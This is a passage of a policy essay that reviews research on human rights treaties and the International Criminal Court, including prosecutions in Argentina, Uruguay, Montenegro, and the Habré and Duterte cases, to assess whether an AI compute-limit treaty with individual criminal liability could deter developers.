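| Type of country | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Democracy, no recent civil war | 12.64 |
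| Non-democracy, recent civil war | 2.83 |
| Non-democracy, no recent civil war (comparison group) | 1 |
| Democracy, recent civil war | 0.37 |

Non-democracies that had fought civil wars joined almost three times as fast as peaceful ones, as the theory predicts. But peaceful democracies joined about four and a half times as fast again, so it is generous to describe both groups, as Simmons and Danner do, as the court's readiest members. The claim holds up better when they sort countries by the rule of law instead of democracy. The ratios are then 2.62 for peaceful countries with strong legal systems and 2.70 for war-torn countries with weak ones, although the 2.62 narrowly misses statistical significance. (One passage in the article gives 2.6 for peaceful democracies too, which doesn't match the table of results.)

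The last row, on democracies with a recent civil war, matters most for AI. These countries had reason to fear an outside prosecutor and little credibility to gain, and they joined at about a third of the comparison group's rate. The United States would be in much the same position if an AI treaty came with an international court, because it has both the companies at risk of prosecution and its own courts that could try them.

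Countries with large armed forces were also slower to join. Simmons and Danner's estimate implies that having ten times as many soldiers roughly halved the rate of joining, assuming they used natural logarithms. They suggest that a large military provides more potential defendants and lobbies harder against the court. A large AI industry would presumably do the same.

### Joining because it costs nothing

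Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reach a different conclusion about the violent non-democracies. They agree that peaceful democracies were the most likely to join, but find that non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out. They call this a "participation problem" because the court needs the cooperation of the states with the strongest reasons to avoid it.

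Dutton gives a reason to expect this pattern. A government can avoid trouble with the court either by having a good human rights record or by having capable, independent courts that deal with offenders at home. But the judges in The Hague make the final decision on whether domestic courts have done so, so a cautious government would not rely on its courts alone. A good record is therefore close to a necessary condition for joining. In an AI treaty, the equivalent of a good record is having no company near the compute limit. Dutton's reasoning implies that many countries without frontier developers would join.

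The two studies disagree about a fairly small number of countries, and the result can depend on which ones count as violent or undemocratic. Later events favour the sceptics. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger all joined the court in its early years and are now leaving under military governments that took power between 2020 and 2023. A later government can cancel the commitment with a year's notice, so it is a fairly weak constraint, although the statute keeps a departing state bound by the duties it took on as a member.

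Pressure from other countries also affects who joins. *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court* (Goodliffe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) used monthly data from 1998 to 2004 and found that the behaviour of the states in a country's dependence network strongly affected whether and when it signed and ratified. A country's dependence network is the set of states that control things it values, measured through trade, military alliances and shared membership of international organisations. Simmons and Danner found that ratification by neighbours made no difference but that military allies of EU countries joined nearly three times as fast, which is compatible with this result. If the same is true for AI treaties, smaller countries would follow whichever power they depend on. The United States and China are much harder to pressure, although they depend on each other and on a few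 chip-making countries.

Practical obstacles also affect whether countries join. Countries that had to amend their constitutions to cooperate with the court joined at about 40 per cent of the rate of those that didn't. An AI treaty that used only national courts would avoid many of these obstacles. *Sovereignty Relinquished*, a study of the two main UN human rights covenants, similarly found that governments cared more about the burden of a treaty's monitoring and enforcement provisions than about the rights it covered.

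### Dictators who benefit from the court

A government may also join because it expects the court to prosecute its enemies. The Rome Statute tries to prevent this one-sided use by having states refer a whole situation to the prosecutor, who can then investigate the government as well as the rebels. Simmons and Danner therefore doubted that this motive explained much, and pointed out that governments in the middle of a civil war were no quicker to join.

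Newer research is more critical. *The Politics of Punishment* (2024), by Leslie Johns and Francesca Parente, examines why dictators join the International Criminal Court. Their shorter account, *Dictators and the ICC*, reports that dictators who joined were half as likely to lose office afterwards as before. They conclude that the court has helped dictators prosecute opponents and stay in power.

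The halving may not be due to joining, because a dictator has always been in power longer after joining than before, and rulers who have survived for years tend to be harder to remove. But the motive is plausible, since a government controls the evidence, the witnesses and access to the country, and a prosecutor who wants its cooperation may concentrate on the rebels.

An AI treaty could be misused in the same way. A government might welcome a duty to prosecute because it gives it a pretext for jailing the head of a company that competes with a state-backed laboratory. Judging by the number of prosecutions, the government would then appear to be enforcing the treaty while the most dangerous project continued. A treaty agency should therefore check which projects prosecutors have left alone.

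### Early evidence that treaties do little

Early research on what happens after ratification was discouraging. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaty often had worse records than otherwise similar countries that had not. Dutton cites a simple comparison from the article, in which countries with the most recorded torture were about as likely to have ratified the Convention against Torture as countries with none.

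Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) covered government repression from 1976 to 1999. The average state ratified more treaties over that period, but monitors also reported a growing share of states as repressive. Ratification was not associated with better treatment of citizens and was sometimes associated with worse. They called this the "paradox of empty promises", arguing that governments ratify for show because nobody makes them comply. But they also found better practices in countries with stronger links to international civil society, so the human rights movement may have helped even where the treaties alone did not.

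These studies don't show that treaties cause abuse. A government in the middle of a crackdown may face more foreign pressure to ratify, and the crackdown would then look like a result of ratification. But if well-behaved governments ratify first, treaties look more effective than they are. Researchers have to remove both selection effects before they can learn much from the data about what a treaty does.

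Simmons is more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She combined statistical models with case studies and found that ratification improves human rights practices on average, including on torture in detention. The gains were concentrated in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She argues that treaties work through domestic politics, by giving citizens a new argument in court and a reason to organise. This adds little where rights are already secure, and acting on it is too dangerous where the government crushes all opposition. In the countries between, people have both a reason to use the treaty and a chance of success.

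China is a stable autocracy, and the United States has been a stable democracy for most of the period these datasets cover. If AI treaties worked the same way, the two leading AI powers would be among the countries where ratification changed the least.

Yonatan Lupu addressed selection more directly in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013). Ordinary matching does not account for a government's attitude to treaties, which is hard to measure. Lupu estimated it from the treaties each state had chosen to join, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. He found that the 1979 women's rights convention still improved women's rights, but he found no significant effect for the Convention against Torture or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

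### When the monitors become stricter

All these results depend on reports by outsiders, mainly Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the reports have become harsher. Monitors have more information than they did in the 1980s, look in more places, and count as torture some police violence that they would once have ignored. Researchers who compare scores from 1985 and 2005 directly may therefore miss a real improvement.

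The same problem can reverse a finding about treaties. In this invented example, ten countries each have the number of torture cases shown. Monitors record 40 per cent of those cases in 1985 and 80 per cent in 2005.

| Year and group | Countries | Actual cases in each | Recorded cases in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, members | 2 | 90 | 36 |
| 1985, non-members | 8 | 100 | 40 |
| 2005, members | 8 | 70 | 56 |
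| 2005, non-members | 2 | 80 | 64 |

Members torture less than non-members in both years, and the true averages are 74 cases for members and 96 for non-members. But pooling the years gives an average of 52 recorded cases for members and about 45 for non-members, so the treaty appears to make torture worse. This happens because most of the observations of members come from 2005, when monitors were stricter.

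Comparing countries only within the same year solves this version of the problem, but it doesn't help if monitors also watch members more closely. Suppose that in 2005 they recorded 80 per cent of cases in member countries but only 65 per cent elsewhere. If they recorded 56 of 70 cases in each member and 52 of 80 in each non-member, the treaty would look harmful even in a same-year comparison.

Fariss accounted for changing standards by estimating the true level of abuse, which nobody observes directly, from several datasets at once. Some score the annual reports, and others count large-scale killings using evidence that investigators continue to revise years later. He let the standard behind the annual reports change over time and assumed that the standard behind the killing data stayed the same. On the corrected scores, human rights have improved, and countries that ratified the Convention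 against Torture have less abuse than others rather than more. A later article by Fariss extended the finding about ratification to human rights treaties more generally.

Critics have focused on the assumption about killings. Cingranelli and Filippov, in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), argued that the upward trend depends heavily on the data on mass killing. Governments may have stopped massacring people without torturing fewer. Fariss's model could then wrongly attribute a real difference between the two trends to stricter reporting on torture. Fariss defended the finding of improvement in a published reply, and the dispute is not settled. Still, his work makes Hathaway's negative association poor evidence that treaties do harm. It provides weaker support for the claim that they do good, because the corrected scores don't remove the selection effect.

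An AI agency would face the same difficulty within a few years. If its inspectors found 10 of 50 banned training runs in the first year and 16 of 20 in the fifth, recorded violations would rise by 60 per cent while actual violations fell by 60 per cent. To show that compliance had improved, the agency would need to publish estimates of how many violations it missed.

### The torture convention against the covenant

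The Convention against Torture and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both prohibit torture, but only the convention has a clause on prosecution, so comparing the two treaties is the closest available substitute for a test of that clause. If the threat of prosecution changes conduct, ratifying the convention should reduce torture more than ratifying the covenant.

Studies that apply the same method to both treaties mostly reach the same result for both. Daniel Hill's *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), which used matching, found that each was associated with worse practices. Lupu, who corrected better for selection, found no significant effect for either. In both studies, only the women's convention was associated with better practices, and it relies on states to change their laws and does not require them to extradite or prosecute. Fariss's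 corrected scores improve the torture convention's record, but they also improve the record of human rights treaties generally, so they are not evidence that the duty to prosecute in particular reduces abuses.

This does not prove that the clause is useless, since an insignificant result can hide a moderate effect. Most countries that joined the convention had already joined the covenant, or did so at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two treaties. The convention also has its own monitoring committee, so even a clear difference would not show whether prosecution was responsible. And many members never seriously carried out the duty to prosecute, so the studies measure the effect of promising to prosecute more than the effect of doing it.

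In another 2013 article, *Best Evidence*, Lupu found that the covenant improved respect for freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but not for physical integrity rights. His explanation, which is more useful for AI, is that courts enforce a treaty only when someone can prove a violation. Governments close newspapers in public, but torture usually happens in a cell where the only witnesses are the victim and the torturers. On this account, a treaty's success depends less on the penalty than on how easily a litigant can obtain evidence.

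A large training run is somewhere between the two. It takes place out of public view, but it needs a data centre, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, and it leaves computer records. With good inspections, it might be easier to prove than torture. An agreement with an individual-liability clause but no inspectors would probably have the same disappointing record as the torture convention.

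### Whether trials reduce repression

The studies of ratification do not rule out that actual trials work better. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink tested this in 2010 with data on 100 countries that had gone through a political transition, and *The Justice Cascade* (Sikkink and Kim 2013) summarises the results. They measured repression with a combined score for summary executions, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Their main explanatory variable was the number of years in which a country had prosecuted officials for human rights violations.

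Countries with prosecutions had less repression than countries without, and repression fell as the number of prosecution years grew. The models controlled for democracy, civil war, wealth, population and earlier repression. But the effect was small, as moving from no prosecution years to the maximum of 20 reduced the repression score by 3.8 per cent.

That may be only the immediate effect, since the models control for past repression and an improvement in one year carries over into the next. If 60 per cent of each improvement carried over every year, the eventual fall would be two and a half times as large, or 9.5 per cent, which is still modest for twenty years of putting officials on trial.

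The link from treaties to conduct is weaker still, because joining a treaty produces only some extra trials. By the rough figures in Dancy and Sikkink's study, full commitment to individual-liability treaties raises the yearly chance of a transitional trial from 15 to 29 per cent, or about 2.8 more years with a trial over twenty years. At Kim and Sikkink's rate, these extra trials would reduce repression by about half of one per cent, or perhaps 1.3 per cent with the carry-over. This calculation combines two uncertain estimates from different models, so it shows only the likely scale of the effect. Nobody could reliably detect an effect this small in ratification data.

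Kim and Sikkink found some signs that prosecutions also benefit neighbouring countries. A country with no prosecutions of its own benefited about as much as a country that held them, provided at least four of its neighbours did, perhaps because officials may notice what happens to their counterparts across the border. Trials during civil wars did not make repression worse, although critics such as Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri had warned that the threat of prosecution would prolong wars. In later work, even prosecutions that ended in acquittal were associated with less torture, and trials of senior officials were associated with larger improvements than trials of junior ones.

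If the result on seniority applied to AI companies, prosecutors would do better to charge a chief executive and risk losing than to convict an engineer. The result fits Dancy and Sikkink's view that prosecution burdens even a defendant who goes free.

The main weakness in the evidence is that trials and better conduct may share a cause. A country can try generals only once it has some control over its army, and such a country is also likely to have less torture. The count of prosecution years can never go down, so it partly measures how long a country has had to build better institutions. Controlling for democracy removes only some of this problem. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), which used a newer database and tried harder to account for selection, still found that prosecutions improved physical integrity rights, while amnesties improved civil and political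 rights. Sikkink is also one of its authors, so it is not a fully independent check.

Sikkink and Kim describe research by Olsen and others in which prosecutions combined with amnesties did more for human rights than prosecutions alone. This is surprising because governments usually pass amnesties to prevent trials. One explanation is that many amnesties exclude some crimes or perpetrators, which keeps the potential defendants from uniting to oppose trials. That would be another reason for an AI law to give immunity to engineers who cooperate, since immunity would separate their interests from those of the executives.

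### The international court and killings in civil wars

A court in The Hague might deter people whom national prosecutors would never charge. Simmons and Danner found that civil wars were more likely to pause for at least a year after an undemocratic government joined the ICC, with a hazard ratio of 7.84 compared with similar governments that had not joined. That figure comes from only 16 pauses. When they looked at governments with a weak rule of law instead, the ratio fell to 1.96 and was not significant. They also found that joining made peace agreements more likely in the least accountable countries. Making crimes against humanity an offence in national law did not have this effect, and in countries with a weak rule of law it was associated with fewer peace agreements. This supports their theory, since opponents of such a government would have little faith in its courts.

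Simmons and Danner say they did not show that the court deters atrocities. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons studied this question in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), which measured the intentional killing of civilians by governments and rebels. In a 2014 draft, they had already distinguished "prosecution deterrence", the fear of legal punishment, from "social deterrence", the fear of losing support at home and abroad. They concluded that the court deters some governments and rebel groups that want to appear legitimate, but that rebels who don't care about their reputation had less reason to hold back.

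OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* criticized the "shaky methods" of Jo and Simmons's draft and argued that any deterrent effect was far smaller than they claimed. The credible-commitment theory also makes the court's effect hard to measure. If a government joins because it has decided to reduce violence, killings will fall afterwards even if the court has no effect. In their study of peace agreements, Simmons and Danner tried to isolate the effect of joining by using legal traditions and constitutional hurdles. But they also used the number of human rights treaties a state had ratified, which could easily reflect the same peaceful intentions.

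An active investigation may have a different effect from membership. Alyssa Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017) studied civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. Where leaders faced little risk of punishment at home, the International Criminal Court's involvement made a conflict less likely to end, presumably because they feared that peace would lead to arrest. Hillebrecht and Straus (2016), in *Last week the International Criminal Court convicted a war criminal*, similarly argue that because the court relies on governments to hand people over, potential perpetrators may learn "to win and stay in power, at any cost".

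Given this and Johns and Parente's later findings on dictators, the court probably restrains some governments that care about their reputation, but others can avoid it or turn it to their advantage. An AI company that depends on foreign customers and investors is more like the governments that care about their reputation, while a secret state project is more like the rebels who don't.

The ICC can also affect what national authorities do. Saki's *Forcing War Criminals to Face Justice at Home* summarises research by the political scientist Genevieve Bates in which the threat of ICC prosecution led governments and rebels to include domestic trials in their peace deals. A trial at home keeps the case away from The Hague. An AI treaty with a credible threat of international prosecution might lead to national prosecutions for the same reason, although a promise to hold trials does not guarantee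 convictions, let alone a change in behaviour.

### What treaties in other fields suggest

Human rights treaties may be a poor guide to AI, so it helps to look at other kinds of treaties too. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review of whether treaties work. According to its leader's account, published by Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

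Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues identified enforcement mechanisms as the only design feature that could potentially make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. This is the best cross-field evidence for giving an AI agreement some means of enforcement.

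The review's finding on enforcement is much weaker evidence for prosecuting individuals. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the 2016 plan for a related review, lists fines and "naming and shaming" as enforcement mechanisms, along with legal penalties. A treaty that allows trade sanctions against a state could therefore count as enforced without exposing anyone to prison. The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and shared norms, and less through longer-term legal processes. A duty to prosecute depends heavily on those legal processes, at least until a few well-known trials have changed what professionals think is acceptable.

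*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by two members of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, states only that enforcement "could" make treaties more effective. States tend to accept strong enforcement where they already expect to comply, so treaties with strong enforcement might have done better even without it.

Like the successful trade treaties, an AI treaty would regulate companies, and each government would have an interest in stopping the others from cheating. But trade treaties mostly remove barriers that exporters want removed, so powerful companies press their own governments to comply. A compute limit would stop companies from doing something profitable, so they would lobby against compliance.

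## How prosecutions came about in particular countries

A treaty clause leads to a trial only if someone files a complaint, a judge accepts it and the police arrest the suspect. Dancy and Sikkink followed these steps in Argentina, Montenegro and Uruguay, which they chose to illustrate three routes to a trial. In Argentina, most of the pressure came from domestic campaigners, while in Montenegro it came almost entirely from the European Union. Uruguay's trials needed both domestic and foreign pressure, which Dancy and Sikkink suspect is the usual pattern.

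### Argentina

The armed forces ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and made thousands of people disappear. Campaigners started building a case while the generals were still in power. They sent hundreds of complaints to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates states in the Americas, and persuaded it to visit in 1979. The Commission's 1980 report was the first published call for human rights prosecutions in Argentina.

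In 1985 Argentina's elected government, led by Raúl Alfonsín, put nine former junta members on trial, and the court convicted five of them. The charges came from ordinary criminal law, not from a treaty. Alfonsín then began to fear a coup, and Congress passed two laws that stopped most other cases. One of them, the Due Obedience law of 1987, excused soldiers and police on the ground that they had followed orders. Less than a year earlier, Argentina had ratified the Convention against Torture, which rejects that excuse but did not come into force until a few weeks after the law passed. By the end of 1990 Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, had pardoned the convicted commanders.

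The Due Obedience law did not cover the kidnapping of children. In 1978 Julio Simón, a federal policeman, took part in abducting José Poblete, his wife Gertrudis and their eight-month-old daughter Claudia. The parents disappeared, and a military family raised Claudia under a false identity. The Center for Legal and Social Studies, an Argentine human rights group, pursued Simón through a private prosecution. Its lawyers pointed out that the courts could punish him for taking the child but not for the worse crimes against her parents. They also argued that the amnesty laws breached the American Convention on Human Rights and the Convention against Torture, which Argentine judges could apply directly.

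Judge Gabriel Cavallo accepted both arguments in 2001. In June 2005 the Supreme Court upheld his ruling by seven votes to one, citing an Inter-American Court judgment against Peru. It held that no time limit applied to disappearances. The decision reopened hundreds of cases. A court sentenced Simón to 25 years in 2006, and by 2025 Argentine courts had convicted more than 1,100 people of the dictatorship's crimes.

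Dancy and Sikkink give most of the credit to the campaigners, but politics helped them more than this account suggests. Congress annulled the amnesty laws in 2003 under a new president, Néstor Kirchner, who had appointed four of the nine Supreme Court judges by the time the court ruled. Still, Cavallo's decision came two years before Kirchner took office, so the campaigners had made progress without him. They also defended it in 2017, after the Supreme Court let a convicted torturer shorten his sentence. Huge crowds protested, and Congress changed the law within about a week.

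In Argentina, the treaties mainly helped to remove the amnesties that had blocked prosecution. Prosecutors then mostly charged people under the existing criminal code, since kidnapping and murder had always been crimes. Prosecutors of AI developers would have no such code to use, because training a large model is legal unless a statute forbids it. The treaty and the law implementing it would therefore also have to create the offence.

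### Uruguay

Uruguay's generals negotiated their departure and kept enough power to protect themselves. Victims and their families brought hundreds of cases after the return to democracy, but in 1986 Congress passed an amnesty for the military and police. Uruguay ratified the Convention against Torture in the same year. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the amnesty but lost it, which gave the law a democratic mandate. According to Dancy and Sikkink, nobody brought a new human rights case for a decade after the amnesty.

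The Inter-American Commission found in 1992 that the amnesty was incompatible with the American Convention, but this had little effect until the left-wing Broad Front took office in 2005. Many of its members had been imprisoned and tortured under the dictatorship. The new government interpreted the amnesty narrowly, so that it no longer protected civilians who had worked with the military. One of them was Juan María Bordaberry, an elected president who had closed Congress in 1973 with the army's support. A judge indicted him in 2006, and in 2010, when he was 81, a court sentenced him to thirty years in prison. He died the next year under house arrest.

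Uruguay's courts were less supportive of prosecutions than its government. An appeals court refused to let a prosecutor charge officers with forced disappearance, because Uruguay had not ratified the regional convention on that crime until 1996. In 2011 Congress tried to settle the matter with a law that classed the dictatorship's crimes as crimes against humanity. Dancy and Sikkink called the law historic, but in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions as retroactive. Trials continued, and more former officers have gone to prison since Uruguay created a specialised prosecutor's office in 2018.

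Of everything in this history, AI treaty drafters seem least likely to plan for the role of voters. A second attempt to overturn Uruguay's amnesty by popular vote also failed, narrowly, in 2009. A majority that can decline to punish torturers could also decline to punish the head of a company whose products it uses every day.

### Montenegro

Montenegro's courts can apply treaties directly, and treaties override domestic law where the two conflict, but hardly anyone in the country was asking for trials. Many of the victims of the wars of the 1990s were Bosnian Muslims, Albanians or others with little support in Montenegrin politics. The pressure for trials came from the European Union, which Montenegro wanted to join. The EU at first concentrated on getting Serbia and Montenegro, then a single state, to hand suspects over to the UN tribunal in The Hague, and took less interest in domestic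 trials.

In 2008 the UN Committee against Torture told Montenegro to speed up its war crimes investigations. In May 2009, with its application for EU membership pending, the country began trying former army reservists for torturing prisoners at a camp in Morinj. A year later a court convicted six of them and sentenced them to between one and four years in prison. In November 2010 the European Commission published its opinion on the application without specifically mentioning human rights prosecutions. Shortly afterwards an appeals court annulled the sentences, reportedly because the case was "political".

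Dancy and Sikkink imply that the court became more lenient once the EU stopped paying attention. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence of the judges' motives, and four of the men in the Morinj case still received final sentences of two to four years in 2014, after retrials. But the High Court acquitted nine former police officials who had deported 79 Bosnian prisoners to Serb-controlled territory, where the prisoners were almost certain to face torture. It did so partly because Montenegro had not formally been at war with Bosnia.

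So foreign pressure alone did produce trials, and eventually convictions, but the results look like the minimum that would satisfy the foreigners.

### Hissène Habré and the duty to extradite or prosecute

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission later estimated that his government killed 40,000 people. He fled to Senegal, which had ratified the Convention against Torture in 1986, so his case directly tested the treaty's duty to extradite or prosecute.

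Chadian victims filed a complaint in Dakar in January 2000, and a judge indicted Habré within days. The higher courts dismissed the case because Senegal had never passed a law allowing its courts to try foreigners for torture committed abroad. In 2001, its highest criminal court held that the convention could not fill the gap by itself, even though Senegal's constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws.

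Habré's victims had already taken their case to Belgium, where some of them lived. A Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant in 2005, but a Senegalese court declined to rule on extradition because Habré had been a head of state. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, passed the question to the African Union, which told Senegal in 2006 to try Habré itself. Senegal then changed its laws but said it could not start without money from donors. Negotiations over the budget lasted until the end of 2010.

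In 2009, Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, for failing to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, under the Convention against Torture. In its 2012 judgment, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite*, the court held that Senegal had broken the convention and must submit the case to prosecutors "without further delay" if it did not extradite him. Neither lack of money nor domestic law excused the delay. The court also held that Belgium could sue simply because it was a party to the convention, whether or not any victim had been Belgian. This matters a great deal for AI because it means a government can enforce a duty to prosecute without having been harmed itself.

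Wade had lost the presidency to Macky Sall four months before the judgment, and Sall was willing to hold a trial. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court in Dakar, which in May 2016 convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture and sentenced him to life. Over twelve years, Wade had found a new reason for delay each time an earlier one was removed, and it is impossible to know whether he would have obeyed the judgment.

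Habré's victims did much of the prosecutors' work. They interviewed hundreds of fellow survivors, and in 2001 they and lawyers working with them found the abandoned files of his political police, which named more than 12,000 victims. The special court's initial budget was under €9 million, while *When Prosecution is Not Enough* (Cavallaro and O'Connell, 2020) puts the cost of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia at about $3 billion for just over 100 defendants, or nearly $30 million each.

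### The arrest of Rodrigo Duterte

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is supposed to act when national authorities will not. According to Cavallaro and O'Connell, by 2019 it had charged 37 people with mass atrocities in seventeen years and convicted only four, and most of the others had never been arrested. They argue that accountability comes mainly from domestic politics and courts, and that the ICC should do more to support them. Cavallaro is a former president of the Inter-American Commission, one of the bodies they want the ICC to imitate, but the histories of Argentina and Uruguay support their argument.

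Duterte's case fits the argument too, although his trial is taking place in The Hague. As president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, he led a "war on drugs" in which, by the police's own figures, 6,252 people died. He withdrew the country from the court in 2019, but the court kept its power over earlier crimes. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had run for election alongside Duterte's daughter and at first refused to cooperate with the court. After the two families fell out, Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport in March 2025 and put him on a plane to the Netherlands.

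The Philippine government could point to a 2009 law on international crimes, which allows the authorities to surrender suspects to an international court. Congress passed the law before the Philippines joined the ICC, and it stayed in force after Duterte withdrew the country. The Supreme Court has not decided whether his arrest was lawful. *Supreme Court junks bid to question Duterte's arrest, ICC transfer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed his children's petitions by nine votes to four because no Philippine court could now order his release. One dissenting judge thought the surrender clause was unconstitutional.

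Duterte pleaded not guilty on 30 November to three charges covering more than 80 killings, according to Interaksyon's *Duterte denies crimes against humanity charges at ICC trial* (2026). His lawyers deny there was any state policy to kill. Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC for alleged crimes* (2026) adds that lawyers will represent more than 500 relatives of the alleged victims, and that a verdict is unlikely before 2028. Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast is the only other former national leader who has appeared before the court over crimes allegedly committed in office. The judges acquitted him in 2019.

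Ronald dela Rosa, the police chief who ran Duterte's drug war and is now a senator, has been harder to catch. When the ICC sought him, he hid for six months, took refuge in the Senate building, and then slipped out early on 14 May 2026 after a night of gunfire. BusinessWorld's *Philippine Supreme Court junks bid to block transfer of senator to ICC* (2026) reported six days later that the Supreme Court had refused to block his arrest but nobody knew where he was.

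### Warrants that states ignored

Other suspects don't need to hide. Several ICC members welcomed Omar al-Bashir while he was president of Sudan, despite their duty to arrest him. According to Head Topics' *Rodrigo Duterte trial opens at ICC over 85 murders in drug war* (2026), four serving national leaders now face warrants: Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel, Vladimir Putin of Russia, Hibatullah Akhundzada of Afghanistan and Min Aung Hlaing of Myanmar.

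A member that ignores a warrant faces few consequences. Netanyahu spent four days in Hungary in April 2025 without being arrested. ABC Color's *La CPI celebra que Hungría frene su salida del tribunal* (2026) reports that the court's judges found Hungary had ignored their requests for consultation and referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' annual meeting. The assembly can criticise a member but has no real means of punishing one. Hungary stopped its withdrawal from the court only when Viktor Orbán lost power. His successor, Péter Magyar, had promised in April 2026 to stay, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*. The court criticised Tajikistan in March 2026 for failing to arrest Putin. Tajikistan failed to arrest him on a second visit, and on 20 November it gave notice that it was leaving the court.

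### Withdrawals and sanctions

Seven members are now leaving the ICC. The departures of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger take effect in June 2027, according to Africanews' *Rights group urges African nation members to stand by the ICC* (2026). The United States has encouraged the trend, and a State Department spokesperson told the Associated Press that it would welcome "more announcements in the future". Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain every withdrawal. The three Sahel countries announced theirs before the US campaign began.

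American sanctions could do more damage than the withdrawals. The measures announced in October 2026 penalise companies and individuals that provide services to the court, which needs banking, email and evidence storage to function. Most take effect on 7 April 2027, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). The US government wants the court's powers limited to nationals of member states. Diplomats quoted in the same report doubted that members would accept this, though some were willing to "clarify" the position of sitting leaders of non-member states.

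Sanctions and visa restrictions have already made it difficult for the International Criminal Court's members to meet in the United States. They moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague for this reason, according to the court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). The members also removed the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July for serious misconduct, and they don't expect to elect a replacement until December 2027.

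At a summit in November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration, which may be the most discouraging event of the year for an AI treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that the leaders expressed concern for state consent and the immunity of officials, and warned international courts not to "abuse their jurisdiction". China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, apparently agree that foreign judges should not try their people. Any prosecution of an American or Chinese developer would therefore have to take place in the developer's own country, at least for now.

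### What the prosecutions had in common

| Case | Organised victims | Judges | Change of government | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Strong throughout | Struck down the amnesties | 1983 and 2003 | Inter-American Commission and Court |
| Uruguay | Strong, then dormant after the lost referendum | Divided and cautious | 2005 | Inter-American Commission and Court |
| Montenegro | Weak at home | Annulled the first convictions | Little change in who governed | EU membership talks |
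| Habré | Strong in Chad and abroad | Senegal's courts refused the case | 2012, in Senegal | Belgium, the African Union and the International Court of Justice |
| Duterte | Strong | Declined to order his return | 2022, then a split in the ruling alliance | ICC warrant |

Every case in the table involved outside pressure, but it often achieved nothing for years. Cases usually moved forward once the suspect lost his protector. Habré had been out of power for more than two decades when Wade's defeat exposed him to trial, and Bordaberry had been out even longer when the Broad Front won. Duterte lost his protection when his daughter's alliance with Marcos collapsed. Montenegro is the exception and has the weakest results.

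All five cases reached a courtroom, so they don't indicate how often efforts to prosecute fail under the same conditions. Brazil, for example, had organised victims and, from 2011, a president who had herself been tortured under military rule. The Inter-American Court had ruled against Brazil's amnesty in November 2010. But judges who are independent of the government may still side with the accused, and Brazil's Supreme Court had upheld the amnesty earlier that year. Fifteen years later, nobody had a lasting criminal conviction for the dictatorship's crimes.

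### A breach that has harmed nobody

If an American company secretly trained a model above a treaty's limit and nothing went wrong, there would be no victims to organise. The United States has independent judges, and a presidential election every four years might remove a company executive's political protection. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a trial there would depend on whether the leadership wanted one. Outside pressure is the only condition that would probably be stronger than in the human rights cases, because a hidden training run could threaten every other government.

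Waiting for an election would also take too long. Simón went to prison 28 years after he abducted the Poblete family, and a verdict on Duterte will come at least ten years after the last killing he is charged with. Delay weakens deterrence even if the sentence is certain to follow. In the earlier example, a chief executive gained $10 million from a banned run, and a 5 per cent chance of prison was as bad for her as losing $12.5 million. If she discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and prison comes five years later than she had assumed, the threat is only as bad as losing about $9.8 million, so she approves the run. If prison comes twenty years later, the equivalent loss is $4.7 million.

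In a case against AI developers, whistleblowers could supply much of the evidence that victims supplied in these cases. An engineer who worked on the training run would know who approved it and where the records were. But evidence can go unused for years. Edgar Matobato, who said he had been one of Duterte's hired killers, testified to the Philippine Senate in September 2016, and Duterte was not arrested until 2025. Victims' relatives also kept filing petitions, lobbying politicians and finding new courts, often for decades. A whistleblower has less reason to keep pursuing a case and will probably also have to find a new job.

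Financial rewards might encourage private people to bring cases. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it, and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the court awards. An AI law could offer something similar for breaches of the compute limit. However, these are civil cases, so they cannot lead to prison sentences, and the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss them. They would mainly help by bringing evidence to court, where a reluctant prosecutor would find it awkward to ignore.

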